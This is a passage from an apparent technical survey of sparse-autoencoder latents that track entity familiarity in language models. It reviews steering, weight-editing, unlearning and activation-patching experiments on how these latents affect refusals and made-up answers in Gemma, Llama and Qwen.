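Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the predictability of tokens alone cannot explain the latents. The last part of a famous name is usually easy to predict from the first part, so the latents might track how easily the model could predict the token it has just read, rather than familiarity. To test this, they used FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and correlated each latent's activation with the probability the model had given to the token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and 0.000 for the unknown-entity latent. They call such correlations negligible.

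That reply is more convincing for the unknown-entity latent than for the known-entity one. Both latents are active on only about one token in 200, and a signal that rare will have a low correlation with almost anything. If a latent is on for a share q of all tokens, and those tokens are d standard deviations more predictable than the others, the correlation is

r = d √(q(1 − q))

The known-entity latent is active on 0.6% of tokens, so the square root is 0.077, and a correlation of 0.067 implies that d is about 0.9. If one treats the latent as simply on or off, the tokens that activate it are considerably more predictable than average. The same calculation gives a d of about 0.7 for Gemma 2 9B but less than 0.1 for Llama. Predictability could therefore explain part of what the known-entity latents track in Gemma, but very little in Llama.

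If the explanation held for unknown-entity latents, the correlations would be clearly negative. They were practically zero in both Gemma models and slightly positive (0.047) in Llama. Ferrando and colleagues did observe that the tokens that activate these latents tend to have lower probabilities than usual, but they describe the effect as modest. Low probability also seems unlikely to explain a case like "20 Angry Men", since "Men" is surely easy to predict after "20 Angry".

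The other simple explanation is that the latents react to names that sound invented. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, for example, describes another Gemma Scope latent, at layer 22 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, that was active on 88% of questions about fake entities and on none about real ones. That is a much cleaner separation than Che and Li found for latent 11898. But the fake entities had names like "Norlandia", which even a reader who knows little geography would find suspicious. These names are easier to recognize as fake, which probably explains much of the difference.

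The researchers answer that the model also separates obscure real entities from common ones. The output of one attention head at layer 9 separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. This supports a graded familiarity signal somewhere in the model, but the latent at layer 22 could still be responding to how a name sounds. Obscure places such as Nauru may also have less ordinary names than places such as France. The 283 new songs remain the better evidence against an explanation based on how names sound, because their titles are neither invented nor altered.

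### Uncertainty about an answer

A model can recognise the German city of Detmold and still get its elevation wrong, so Ferrando and colleagues ran a separate search for latents that predict wrong answers.

For this they needed a chat model, which could decline to answer a question but might answer anyway. Gemma Scope has no dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so they used Gemma 2B IT, a chat model from the previous generation, with a dictionary for the thirteenth of its 18 layers. They removed every question that the model refused and compared correct answers with errors. They left players out of the comparison because the model refused almost all questions about them.

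They read the hidden state after the question, at the word "model" in the marker that opens the model's turn. They compared each latent's average activation before correct answers with its average before errors, and divided the difference by its standard error. Unlike a count of how often a latent is active, this measure can detect one that is always somewhat active but becomes more active before a mistake. As in the first search, they kept the latent with the best result on its worst entity type.

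On test questions, the chosen latent separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.732. The web text that activates it most includes statements that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation", that a game's platforms are still to be announced, and that police have not disclosed a man's condition. The latent also raises the scores of words connected with being unknown. Ferrando and colleagues also found similar latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

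This latent also differs from the recognition latents in its position and in the text that activates it. In the sentences that Ferrando and colleagues used to find the recognition latents, the name comes before the relation, so a latent at "Detmold" cannot depend on whether the relation is the country or the elevation. A latent at the end of a question can depend on both the name and the relation. The text that activates the uncertainty latent needn't contain an unfamiliar name. It is mostly about missing information, which is a topic people write about as well as a condition the model may be in.

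The two kinds of signal probably overlap. Models make more errors about entities they don't recognise, so a latent that tracked only familiarity would still predict some errors. Cheang and colleagues found that probes at the end of the prompt easily detected errors about unfamiliar people but scored only 0.69 on errors about people the model had learned about. The latent's 0.732 score covers both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how well the latent detects errors about familiar entities.

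### Would another dictionary contain the same latents?

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, and a different random start, or seed, can lead to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each latent with its closest counterpart in the other dictionary. They counted a latent as shared if the direction it reads from the hidden state and the direction it writes back each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding direction of the same counterpart.

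Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents each, trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M from different seeds, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per dictionary, the overlap was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Many of the unshared latents had clear interpretations, so an interpretable latent may be missing from a dictionary trained from another seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the hidden state but should not be treated as a list of the features the model really uses.

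It is uncertain how far this applies to Gemma Scope, because the overlap depends on the type of autoencoder, and Paulo and Belrose did not test the JumpReLU type used there. The overlap was higher for an older type that uses the ReLU function than for TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similar latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma do not count as independent rediscoveries.

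Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, partly answer the doubt. For each latent, they estimated how likely a similar one is to reappear under a new seed. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the hidden state and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. But groups of unstable latents reflected the same few dimensions of the hidden state across seeds, and each dictionary divided those dimensions up differently.

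If the same holds for entity recognition, another seed might produce separate latents for unfamiliar people and unfamiliar places where Gemma Scope has a single general one. The search would then find lower minimum scores, even though the model was the same. A latent's index, and even its generality, may therefore depend partly on the dictionary. The finding that some latent separates known from unknown entities seems safer, because Ferrando and colleagues repeated it with Llama Scope, which another group trained on a different model.

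### The same search in newer models

In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the discovery step in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a TopK autoencoder. The best latent, at layer 31, separated known from unknown entities of different types with an AUROC of 0.814, and the signal again peaked in the middle of the network. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.73 to 0.90. Together with the Gemma and Llama results, this makes it unlikely that the latents are peculiar to one model family or one type of autoencoder.

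Vicentino also compared the latent with a linear probe at layer 32, which reached 0.887, and with the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, which reached 0.859. The confidence intervals of the latent and the probe overlap, and Vicentino concludes that the latent's advantage is interpretability rather than better classification. A single latent is one direction from a fixed set, whereas a probe can combine every direction that carries some of the signal. The familiarity signal is probably spread over more directions than the one a search selects.

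Other researchers have since adopted the method. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses recognition latents to help make a model forget an entity. Its example of a known entity is Harry Potter, and its example of an unknown one is the synthetic name Jaime Vasquez. Since Harry Potter is fictional, this is consistent with the latents indicating whether an entity is familiar to the model rather than whether it exists. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder built a dataset of questions about unknown entities and used sparse projections to extract directions associated with making up facts about them. Anthropic has also described features for known entities in its Claude models.

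*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Each dictionary for a base model has a counterpart adapted to the chat version. Researchers could run the search on both versions and check whether chat training changes the recognition latents. Ferrando and colleagues could not do this for Gemma 2 2B because the original Gemma Scope covered only its base version.

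## Steering experiments on attribute extraction and refusal

Ferrando and colleagues added the directions of their known-entity and unknown-entity latents to a model's residual stream to test whether the latents influence what it writes. They measured changes in attention, in refusals and in the model's answers about whether it knew an entity. Other researchers have since repeated the refusal experiment or run similar ones on other models, with mixed results.

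### From the name to the extracted attribute

Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching to confirm that Gemma 2 2B recalls facts in much the same steps as GPT-2 and Pythia. Two of the heads that extract attributes from the name, head 5 in layer 18 (L18H5) and head 3 in layer 20 (L20H3), mattered for all four entity types. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the tokens that L18H5 promoted most included "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, while L20H3 promoted "NBA" and "basketball". For the city of Detmold, L20H3 promoted "German" and "Germany".

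Both heads attend more to the names of known entities than those of unknown ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama-2, but it did not show whether heads respond to a familiarity signal or simply to the missing facts. Steering can help separate these explanations because it changes activations along the familiarity direction without deliberately adding or removing facts about the entity.

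The proposed path starts at the last token of a name such as Wilson Brown, where the unknown-entity latent is active in the residual stream as it enters layer 15. In a later layer, an extraction head multiplies the vector x at that token by a matrix W_K to get a key. It then compares the key with the query q from the final position:

score = q · (W_K x) / √n

Here n is the number of entries in the key. Suppose that somebody adds the latent's direction d with strength α. Leaving aside normalisation, position encoding and the layers in between, the new score is

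score′ = score + α q · (W_K d) / √n

If q · (W_K d) is negative, steering lowers the name's attention score whatever else the name's vector contains. For example, suppose a head gives the name 60% of its attention, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and steering lowers the score by 1.5. This multiplies the odds by e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, and the name's share falls to 25%. The head now moves less than half as much information from the name to the final position, so the attribute stored there adds less to the answer's score.

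Attention changed as this account predicts. Adding the unknown-entity direction lowered attention to the name even when the entity was known, and adding the known-entity direction raised attention to the names of unknown entities. The changes were largest in the extraction heads. Ferrando and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length. This control matters because the model normalises each token's vector before computing its key, so adding any long vector shrinks the contribution of everything else at that token.

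They then compared each recognition latent with ten random latents from the same layer, using 100 prompts and averaging over the later attention heads. The table shows in how many of the ten comparisons the recognition latent changed attention significantly more in the expected direction than the random one.

| Latent added | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity latent | 10 | 10 | 7 |
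| Unknown-entity latent | 9 | 1 | 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the best unknown-entity latent thus hardly differed from a random one. The second-best latent passed nine of the ten tests, so the effect may exist in this model too, but trying a second latent after the first failed makes a positive result easier to get. This result also shows that the latent that best separates known from unknown names need not be the one that most influences attention.

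These experiments measured the heads' attention under steering, not the attributes they extracted. The evidence for the last step of the path therefore comes from the patching results, which show that the heads normally carry the answer. Reducing attention to "Jordan" can keep "basketball" from reaching the final position, but increasing attention to "Brown" cannot supply a sport that the early layers never added, and would presumably just strengthen whatever weak associations the name has.

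### Making a chat model refuse

For the refusal experiment, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and turned their unfinished sentences into questions. They counted an answer as a knowledge refusal if it contained one of a set of typical phrases, such as a statement that the model lacks access to real-time information. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and added a latent's direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. The strength α was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector.

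Without steering, the model refused some questions in every entity type. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it refuse nearly all of them. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it changed some answers. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but with the known-entity direction added, it made up an answer. In another example, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player.

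For comparison, the researchers averaged refusals over ten random latents, added at the same layer and strength. This control tests whether any large change to the activations makes the model refuse. It is less informative if random changes of that size garble the text, because garbled text contains no refusal phrases.

They also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they computed

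W′ = W − W dᵀ d

where d is the latent's direction as a row vector of length 1. The operation subtracts from each row of W the part that lies along d. If d is (1, 0), for instance, a row (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). After this edit, called weight orthogonalization, no component of the model can write along d, and the model refused far fewer questions about unknown entities.

The weight edit is better evidence than steering that ordinary refusals depend on the direction d, because it only removes d and adds nothing. But it removes d at every token and in every layer, so the result does not show that refusals depend on the signal at the name in particular. The edit also weakens other features whose directions partly overlap with d. The comparison with random latents covered only steering, and a similar control for the weight edit would show how much refusals fall after removing an arbitrary direction.

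Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 questions with α = 400, the lower end of the published range. They had another language model classify the responses and counted a response as an abstention only if it gave no substantive answer. By this measure, abstentions rose from 33.0% to 79.0%. When they applied the original method of matching phrases to the same responses, the steered rate was 92.3%. Some responses evidently contain a phrase such as "I do not have access" and then answer the question anyway. The steering effect is large under either rule, and it was similar for all entity types:

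| Entity type | Abstentions without steering | Abstentions with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 35% | 78% |
| Films | 30% | 82% |
| Players | 33% | 80% |
| Songs | 34% | 76% |

Steering also increased three kinds of abstention: expressions of uncertainty, claims that the entity did not exist, and claims that the model lacked the necessary information or tools. In 13 of the 400 cases, the model answered a question on which it had previously abstained. The steering was very strong, however. It raised the latent to a typical value of 117.8 at the entity's name, compared with a maximum of 31.7 without steering.

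The effect does not increase steadily with the steering strength α. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, was born. Without steering the model answered Berlin, and at α = 100 it answered Germany. At 200 and 300 it responded that it had no access to personal details, and at 400 that it could find no information about the player. At 500, within the range used in the main experiment, it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player. At 700 it requested the correct spelling, and from 800 it began calling the player "Leo Barnhart".

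Ferrando and colleagues describe the results in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B as similar but less pronounced. Llama already refused many questions about unknown entities, which left little room for an increase, so they also tested it on questions about known entities. Adding the unknown-entity latent increased Llama's refusals and the weight edit reduced them, but adding the known-entity latent did not reduce them. Across the models, raising a single latent was more effective at causing refusals than at preventing them.

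### Detectors that fail to steer

A direction can perfectly separate real from invented names yet have little effect on refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tests this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A probe at the last token of the prompt separated questions about real and fake entities with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. But adding the difference between the two groups' average hidden states made the model refuse less and invent more. The researchers suggest that this difference mostly reflected how the prompts were built.

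They also amplified their layer-22 latent for fake entities by up to 50 times, but refusals did not change. Ferrando and colleagues achieved near-total refusal in the same model with a latent in an earlier layer. The difference in depth may explain the apparent contradiction. The extraction heads L18H5 and L20H3 run before layer 22, so a change at layer 22 cannot affect their attention to the name. The layer-22 latent may be a by-product of recognition that few of the remaining layers use.

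Directions from the output vocabulary worked better. The researchers averaged the rows of the unembedding matrix for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for more confident openings such as "The". Adding the resulting direction in layers 20 to 25 reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, and the model refused none of the 50 questions about real entities. They then rotated this direction by 15° towards one built from refusal words such as "cannot". On new questions, the model refused 73% of those with obviously invented names and 60% of those with more plausible ones, and wrongly refused 1.8% of those about real entities. This could be useful in practice, but it reveals little about familiarity, because pushing the model towards the first words of a refusal can make it refuse without changing how it registers the name.

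In Qwen3.6-27B, Vicentino found that steering with a single recognition latent had no effect on how well refusals matched what the model did not know. Setting 200 latents to zero had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than expected from random sets of 200. The intervention had made the model confabulate more, although it first looked like a way to control refusals. When a language model checked the answers about known entities, the share of wrong ones had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. Because the model had answered so few questions about the "known" entities correctly before the intervention, the test could hardly have revealed an intervention that preserved knowledge.

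### Why a base model's direction works in the chat version

The recognition latents come from the base model, yet they change refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposes a mechanism the base model already has. A chat model starts with the base model's weights, and Google's further training of Gemma 2 included examples that encourage refusals to reduce made-up answers. To learn from these examples, the model has to distinguish internally between a question about Michael Jordan and one about Wilson Brown. A familiarity direction already does this, so chat training only has to connect it to phrases such as "I do not have access", which may take much smaller changes than learning to recognise unfamiliar names from scratch.

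The transfer fits this account but does not show when the link formed. The base model may already link unfamiliar names to expressions of ignorance, since many people write online that they have never heard of someone. Adding the same direction to the base and chat models, with the same prompts, would help show how much of the link comes from chat training.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports that the cosine similarity between its detection and refusal directions is 0.120 both before and after chat training, and takes this as a sign that their relationship dates from pretraining. But both directions consist entirely of rows of the unembedding matrix. If chat training barely changed that matrix, the similarity would stay the same no matter how much training changed the layers below it. The result is therefore little evidence about whether chat training linked refusal to a familiarity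 signal at the name.

### "Are you sure you know?"

Steering might cause refusals indirectly, by preventing the model from retrieving the requested attribute. Ferrando and colleagues therefore tested a prompt that asks for no attribute: "Are you sure you know the {entity type} {entity name}? Answer yes or no." They steered at the last token of the name and measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

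Without steering, Gemma 2 2B favoured "Yes" even for unknown entities. A model's activations can thus indicate that a name is unfamiliar even when the model answers "Yes" to a question about whether it knows the name. Adding the unknown-entity direction to prompts about known entities moved the answer towards "No". Adding the known-entity direction to prompts about unknown entities moved it further towards "Yes", though the researchers call the effect slight. They compared both changes with the effect of a random latent at the same strength and found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B.

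The result suggests that the latents can influence the output without going through attribute extraction. But the unknown-entity direction might also favour negative answers in general. A good control would be a yes-or-no question about the same name that can be answered without recognising it, such as whether it has more than ten letters.

### Steering refusals in Gemma 4

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka steered the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model without a sparse autoencoder. The experiment used the famous, obscure and invented athletes from the Bielik study, again grouped by fame. To get a familiarity direction, Brzezinka took the average hidden state at the end of the prompt for famous athletes in layer 30 and subtracted the average for the other two groups. The steering rule was

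x′ = x + α (‖x‖ / √3840) d

where 3,840 is the number of entries in the hidden state and d has length 1. A strength of 24 therefore adds a vector about 39% as long as the hidden state (24/√3840), and a strength of 8 adds one about 13% as long. These are much smaller pushes than the ones used on Gemma 2, but Brzezinka applied them at every position, including each new token of the answer.

| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Towards familiar (α = 8) | Towards unfamiliar (α = −24) |
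|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | – |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | – |

Refusals about famous athletes rose steadily with steering strength, from 24% to 100%. Refusals about the obscure and invented athletes combined fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. The results were nearly the same when Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete instead of always taking the most probable next token. None of the steered answers was empty, repetitive, jumbled or in the wrong language.

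Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal, but they damaged between 39% and 100% of the answers. At the doses where familiarity steering had its full effect, the random directions damaged every answer. The control shows that disturbing the model does not usually cause a refusal. Brzezinka acknowledges that it cannot show that familiarity is the only meaningful direction that can cause refusals.

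The model has a separate direction for refusal in layer 44. Brzezinka found it by comparing refused and answered questions about obscure and invented athletes only. It is nearly perpendicular to the familiarity direction (cosine similarity −0.14). Steering away from refusal along this direction lowered the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%. Steering towards refusal raised the rate by only 5 to 7 percentage points, perhaps because it was already high. A high starting rate can't explain why the direction had no effect on famous athletes, whose refusal rate was only 24%. Since Brzezinka derived the direction from unfamiliar names alone, it may capture what leads the model to refuse or answer once it has registered a name as unfamiliar.

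Measurements without steering had also suggested that refusals depend on different signals for famous and unfamiliar athletes. Among famous athletes, the spread of activations at a middle layer predicted which ones the model would refuse to discuss, with an AUROC of 0.955. Among unfamiliar athletes, it predicted refusals hardly better than chance, at about 0.6, but probes on late layers reached 0.96 to 0.98. Steering showed that the familiarity direction does have an effect within the unfamiliar group, although Brzezinka had considered, based on these measurements, that it might not. A signal that hardly varies within a group cannot explain differences between its members, but changing it can still change how the model treats all of them.

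The experiment covers one model and only athletes, with a small sample of 42 names per group. The 95% confidence interval for the famous athletes' initial 24% runs from 14% to 39%, but the changes are far too large to be chance. Brzezinka also tested the directions on the same athletes used to estimate them. On held-out athletes, the familiarity direction separated famous from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.800, almost the same as for the athletes used to build it, but this check did not include steering. Steering with this direction controls refusals completely despite its modest score, whereas the perfect detector in Gemma 2 2B changed them in the wrong direction.

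A more serious limit is that Brzezinka steered at every position while the model was generating text, so the direction could have affected each word of the answer directly, regardless of how the model processed the name. The famous group also differs from the other two in popularity and perhaps in spelling, so the direction may include more than familiarity. Brzezinka concludes only that the direction can strongly steer refusals. Showing that the model's processing of the name leads to refusals in this way would require steering only at prompt positions and testing on new entities.

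### Models that never refuse

Brzezinka chose Gemma 4 because it was the only model in the comparison that refused. Each model gave five answers about each entity in a sample of 240 real and 80 invented ones. Gemma 4 refused in 533 of 1,200 answers about real entities (44%) and 246 of 400 about invented ones (62%). Bielik 11B, Qwen3 14B and PLLuM 12B never refused in 1,600 answers each. The count relies on a list of Polish refusal phrases, so it could miss unusual wording, but two audits matched it in at least 95% of cases.

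Yet probes could separate real from invented names in all four models. Refusal therefore requires more than a signal that probes can detect, most likely training that rewards the model for declining. Nobody has shown that steering could produce refusals in these three models. If they don't connect unfamiliar names with expressions of ignorance, reducing activation along the familiarity direction might only change which false answer they give.

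Gemma's refusals also depended heavily on the type of entity. It refused 58% of questions about real athletes, 64% about writers and 52% about musicians, but only 3% about cities. Brzezinka describes this as caution about biographies in addition to the familiarity signal. Because the steering experiment used athletes, and Gemma often refuses questions about them even without steering, it may overstate how much the same direction would affect answers about an obscure town.

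### Training a name to look unfamiliar

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its effect ends when the researchers stop adding the vector. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* describes a way to make such a change permanent. The aim is for the model to forget a person, and the method trains it to process that person's name like an unknown one. The researchers first find latents whose activation rates on known and unknown names differ by more than 0.4. They then give the model the name alone and reduce the loss

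L = Σ max(z_known + 1, 0) + Σ max(1 − z_unknown, 0)

Each z is a latent's value at the last token of the name, before the autoencoder applies its threshold. The sums run over the known-entity and unknown-entity latents of a layer. The loss reaches zero once every known-entity latent is at −1 or below and every unknown-entity latent is at 1 or above, so training has a definite end point, unlike training that simply penalises correct answers.

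The researchers tested the method on 100 real people with fill-in-the-blank questions, ordinary questions, and prompts designed to extract the information. After training, the accuracy of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.1% to 46.8%, while the best competing method lowered it to 56.9%. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 57.1%, compared with 71.6% for the best competing method. Accuracy on questions about other subjects fell by no more than 1.5 points in either model.

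In a separate test on 20 people, the researchers trained Llama for longer, aiming to stop it from answering any of the questions correctly. They then measured Geva and colleagues' attributes rate, the share of top logit-lens tokens at the name that relate to the person. The rate fell substantially in the middle and later layers. Training the model instead to avoid correct answers left the rate almost unchanged, even though that model had also stopped giving them. The loss targets the recognition latents directly but has no term for attributes, so the fall in the attributes rate suggests that making a name register as unfamiliar can also weaken its enrichment.

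This does not show that the familiarity signal controls enrichment in an ordinary run. The training changed weights in many layers, and the easiest way to make "Stephen King" resemble an unknown name may be to damage the lookup that retrieves facts about him. Llama could also still answer nearly half of the questions in the main test about the people it was supposed to forget.

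## Whether the model uses these signals in ordinary runs

The steering experiments show that a familiarity signal can control refusals, but not that the model relies on it without intervention. Che and Li tested the two recognition latents of Gemma 2 2B at values they take on ordinary questions. The effects on refusal were far smaller than under steering. Directions built from average hidden states had larger effects, but these effects were opposite in Gemma and Llama.

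### How far steering departs from ordinary runs

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under realistic assumptions, a steered hidden state almost never exactly matches one that a prompt can produce. But even a tiny, harmless change would prevent an exact match, so how far steering moves the state matters more.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this distance for directions that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They compared each steering vector with the natural change in the hidden state when a prompt's examples show the task correctly rather than in scrambled pairs. The effective vector was 26 times as long as the median natural change in a Llama model and 77 times as long in a Qwen model, and the vectors had little effect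 at natural length.

They also trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the internal value of a written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the changed state in 80% or 91% of cases, depending on the rules of the puzzle, compared with about 2% after random edits. This is strong evidence that the model uses the state, because the rules determine exactly what should follow from the edit. No such rules determine what should follow from editing a familiarity signal, so researchers need less direct tests.

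### Four claims and three tests

Che and Li separate four claims about a feature. Association means the feature differs between known and unknown entities, including ones outside the original search. Control means changing the feature changes behaviour. Sufficiency means the feature's natural values are enough to reproduce the behaviour, and use means the model's own computation depends on the feature. The recognition latents had already passed tests of association and control, so Che and Li focus their audit on sufficiency and use.

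The tests use pairs of questions of the same type. One question, c₀, is about a known entity, and the other, c₁, is about an unknown one. The feature has the values z₀ and z₁ on them. Let Y(c, z) be the share of questions on which the model abstains, meaning that it gives no substantive answer, when the researchers set the feature to z. The natural contrast is the difference without any intervention:

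Δ = Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)

Installation copies the unknown entity's value into the question about the known one. Removal does the reverse:

installation = (Y(c₀, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)) / Δ

removal = (Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₁, z₀)) / Δ

Downstream rescue starts with an edit in an earlier layer that makes the model abstain less on unknown entities. The researchers keep this edit in place and restore the feature to its natural value in a later layer:

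rescue = (Y_restored − Y_edited) / (Y(c₁, z₁) − Y_edited)

As a made-up example, suppose a model abstains on 70 of 100 questions about unknown entities and on 20 of 100 about known ones, so the natural contrast is 50 percentage points. Installation raises abstentions on known entities from 20 to 30, which is 10/50 = 0.2 of the contrast. Removal lowers abstentions on unknown entities from 70 to 55, which is 15/50 = 0.3 of the contrast. An earlier edit lowers abstentions on unknown entities from 70 to 40, and restoring the feature brings them back to 46, so rescue is 6/30 = 0.2.

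Che and Li measure sufficiency by installation, which gives 0.2 here. They measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue results, because either test can miss a feature that the model uses. The larger result here is 0.3.

### Raising the unknown-entity latent

Before running these tests, Che and Li raised the unknown-entity latent on 400 questions about unknown entities, changing it only at the last token of the name. Without the change, the model abstained on 37.0% of the questions. With the latent set to 15.5, near the 95th percentile of its ordinary values, the model abstained on 38.5%, a change of 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). With the latent set to 117.8, the level that published steering reaches, it abstained on 49.0%, which is 10.5 points more than at 15.5 (interval 6.4 to 14.6).

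The latent could have a small effect per unit at every level, which would explain these results without strong steering switching on a new mechanism. The latent's median value was 4.8, so the natural setting raised it by about 11 units and the high setting by about 112. If abstentions rose in proportion to these increases, the natural setting would add about 1.1 points, close to the 1.5 observed. Whether or not strong steering switches on a new mechanism, the latent's ordinary variation seems to have little effect on abstentions.

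### The rare-alias test

To study the known-entity latent, Che and Li compared pairs of questions that use different names for the same thing, such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?", which ask about the same video game. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points (interval 7.6 to 14.8) and also raised the latent's activation.

They then kept the rare name in the question and copied values from the run with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state at the name recovered nearly all of the gain, 10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0). Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6).

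The whole-state copy succeeded, although such copies often do little. In the tasks that Shih and colleagues studied, replacing the state at one layer gave less than 2% of the gain from replacing it at all the remaining layers. In Gemma, the last token of the name evidently held most of what made the common name more useful, but turning on the known-entity latent did not provide that benefit.

This failure is less surprising if the rare name triggers little enrichment, since a familiarity signal cannot supply a missing genre. The test also measured accuracy rather than refusal, so the latent could still affect whether the model declines to answer.

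### Swapping values between names

Che and Li ran their main tests on Gemma with 148 pairs of questions. The model abstained on 86 of the unknown entities and 45 of the known ones, a contrast of 27.7 percentage points. The table shows the fraction of the natural contrast that installation and removal accounted for, and the fraction of the earlier edit's effect that rescue reversed, with 95% intervals.

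| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not tested |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not tested |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
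| Grammatical agreement latents, Pythia | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

Installing the unknown-entity latent's value raised abstentions on known entities from 45 to 50, and removing it lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 86 to 83. The same two interventions on the known-entity latent raised abstentions on known entities from 45 to 47 and lowered those on unknown entities from 86 to 78. The intervals for all four changes include zero. A language model classified the answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.94 against human labels, so labelling errors could account for some of these changes.

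Che and Li conclude that single latents carry only a small fraction of the contrast. That is the best estimate, but the intervals are wide enough that installing the unknown-entity latent could account for a third of the contrast, and removing the known-entity latent for more than a third.

Part of the weakness arises because the unknown-entity latent is only weakly associated with whether an entity is known, not because the model makes little use of it. On average, the latent was only 4.6 units higher on the unknown entity than on its known partner, less than one standard deviation. A difference that small cannot explain much of the change in how the model answers. Adding a vector of length 16 along the latent's direction is enough to produce it, whereas the published steering adds one of length 400.

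### Opposite results in Gemma and Llama

Che and Li tested whether a broader signal does better by subtracting the average hidden state of known entities from that of unknown ones. They built this direction from a separate set of names, using hidden states at layer 15 in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, again at the last token of the name.

In Gemma, removal had the larger effect, lowering abstentions on unknown entities from 86 to 61, while installation raised abstentions on known entities from 45 to 56. In Llama, with 400 pairs, installation had the larger effect. It raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280, close to the 299 for unknown entities, while removal lowered abstentions on unknown entities only to 287.

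*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two simple circuits that would produce such differences. Suppose a model refuses if either of two signals marks a name as unfamiliar. Installing one signal then causes refusal, but removing one has no effect because the other remains. If refusal requires both signals, removing either one prevents it, while installing one is not enough.

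Gemma's results roughly fit a circuit that needs several signals together. Such a circuit would also explain the weak rescue, since restoring one signal leaves the others disturbed. Llama's results only partly fit a circuit with interchangeable signals. That circuit would explain why installation had a strong effect and removal a weak one, but it should also allow a strong rescue. The earlier edit lowered Llama's abstentions by 50, and restoring the direction brought back only 13. The earlier edit may have changed something else that encourages the model to answer.

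The Gemma result is the best evidence in the audit that refusals depend on information at the name. It doesn't establish that this information is a separate familiarity signal, because a difference between averages includes everything that tends to distinguish known from unknown names, such as how many facts the model has retrieved and how the names are spelled.

Even with natural values, an effect may not be specific to the chosen direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas in Gemma 3 4B, added random directions scaled to the peak values of real latents. Between 40% and 72% of them, depending on the layer, changed the model's text consistently enough to pass the study's screening. Most of these effects had no clear theme, so they are a poor explanation for Llama's shift towards abstaining. Still, a random direction of matched size would be a useful comparison in the Llama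 experiment.

### Can the tests detect a feature that matters?

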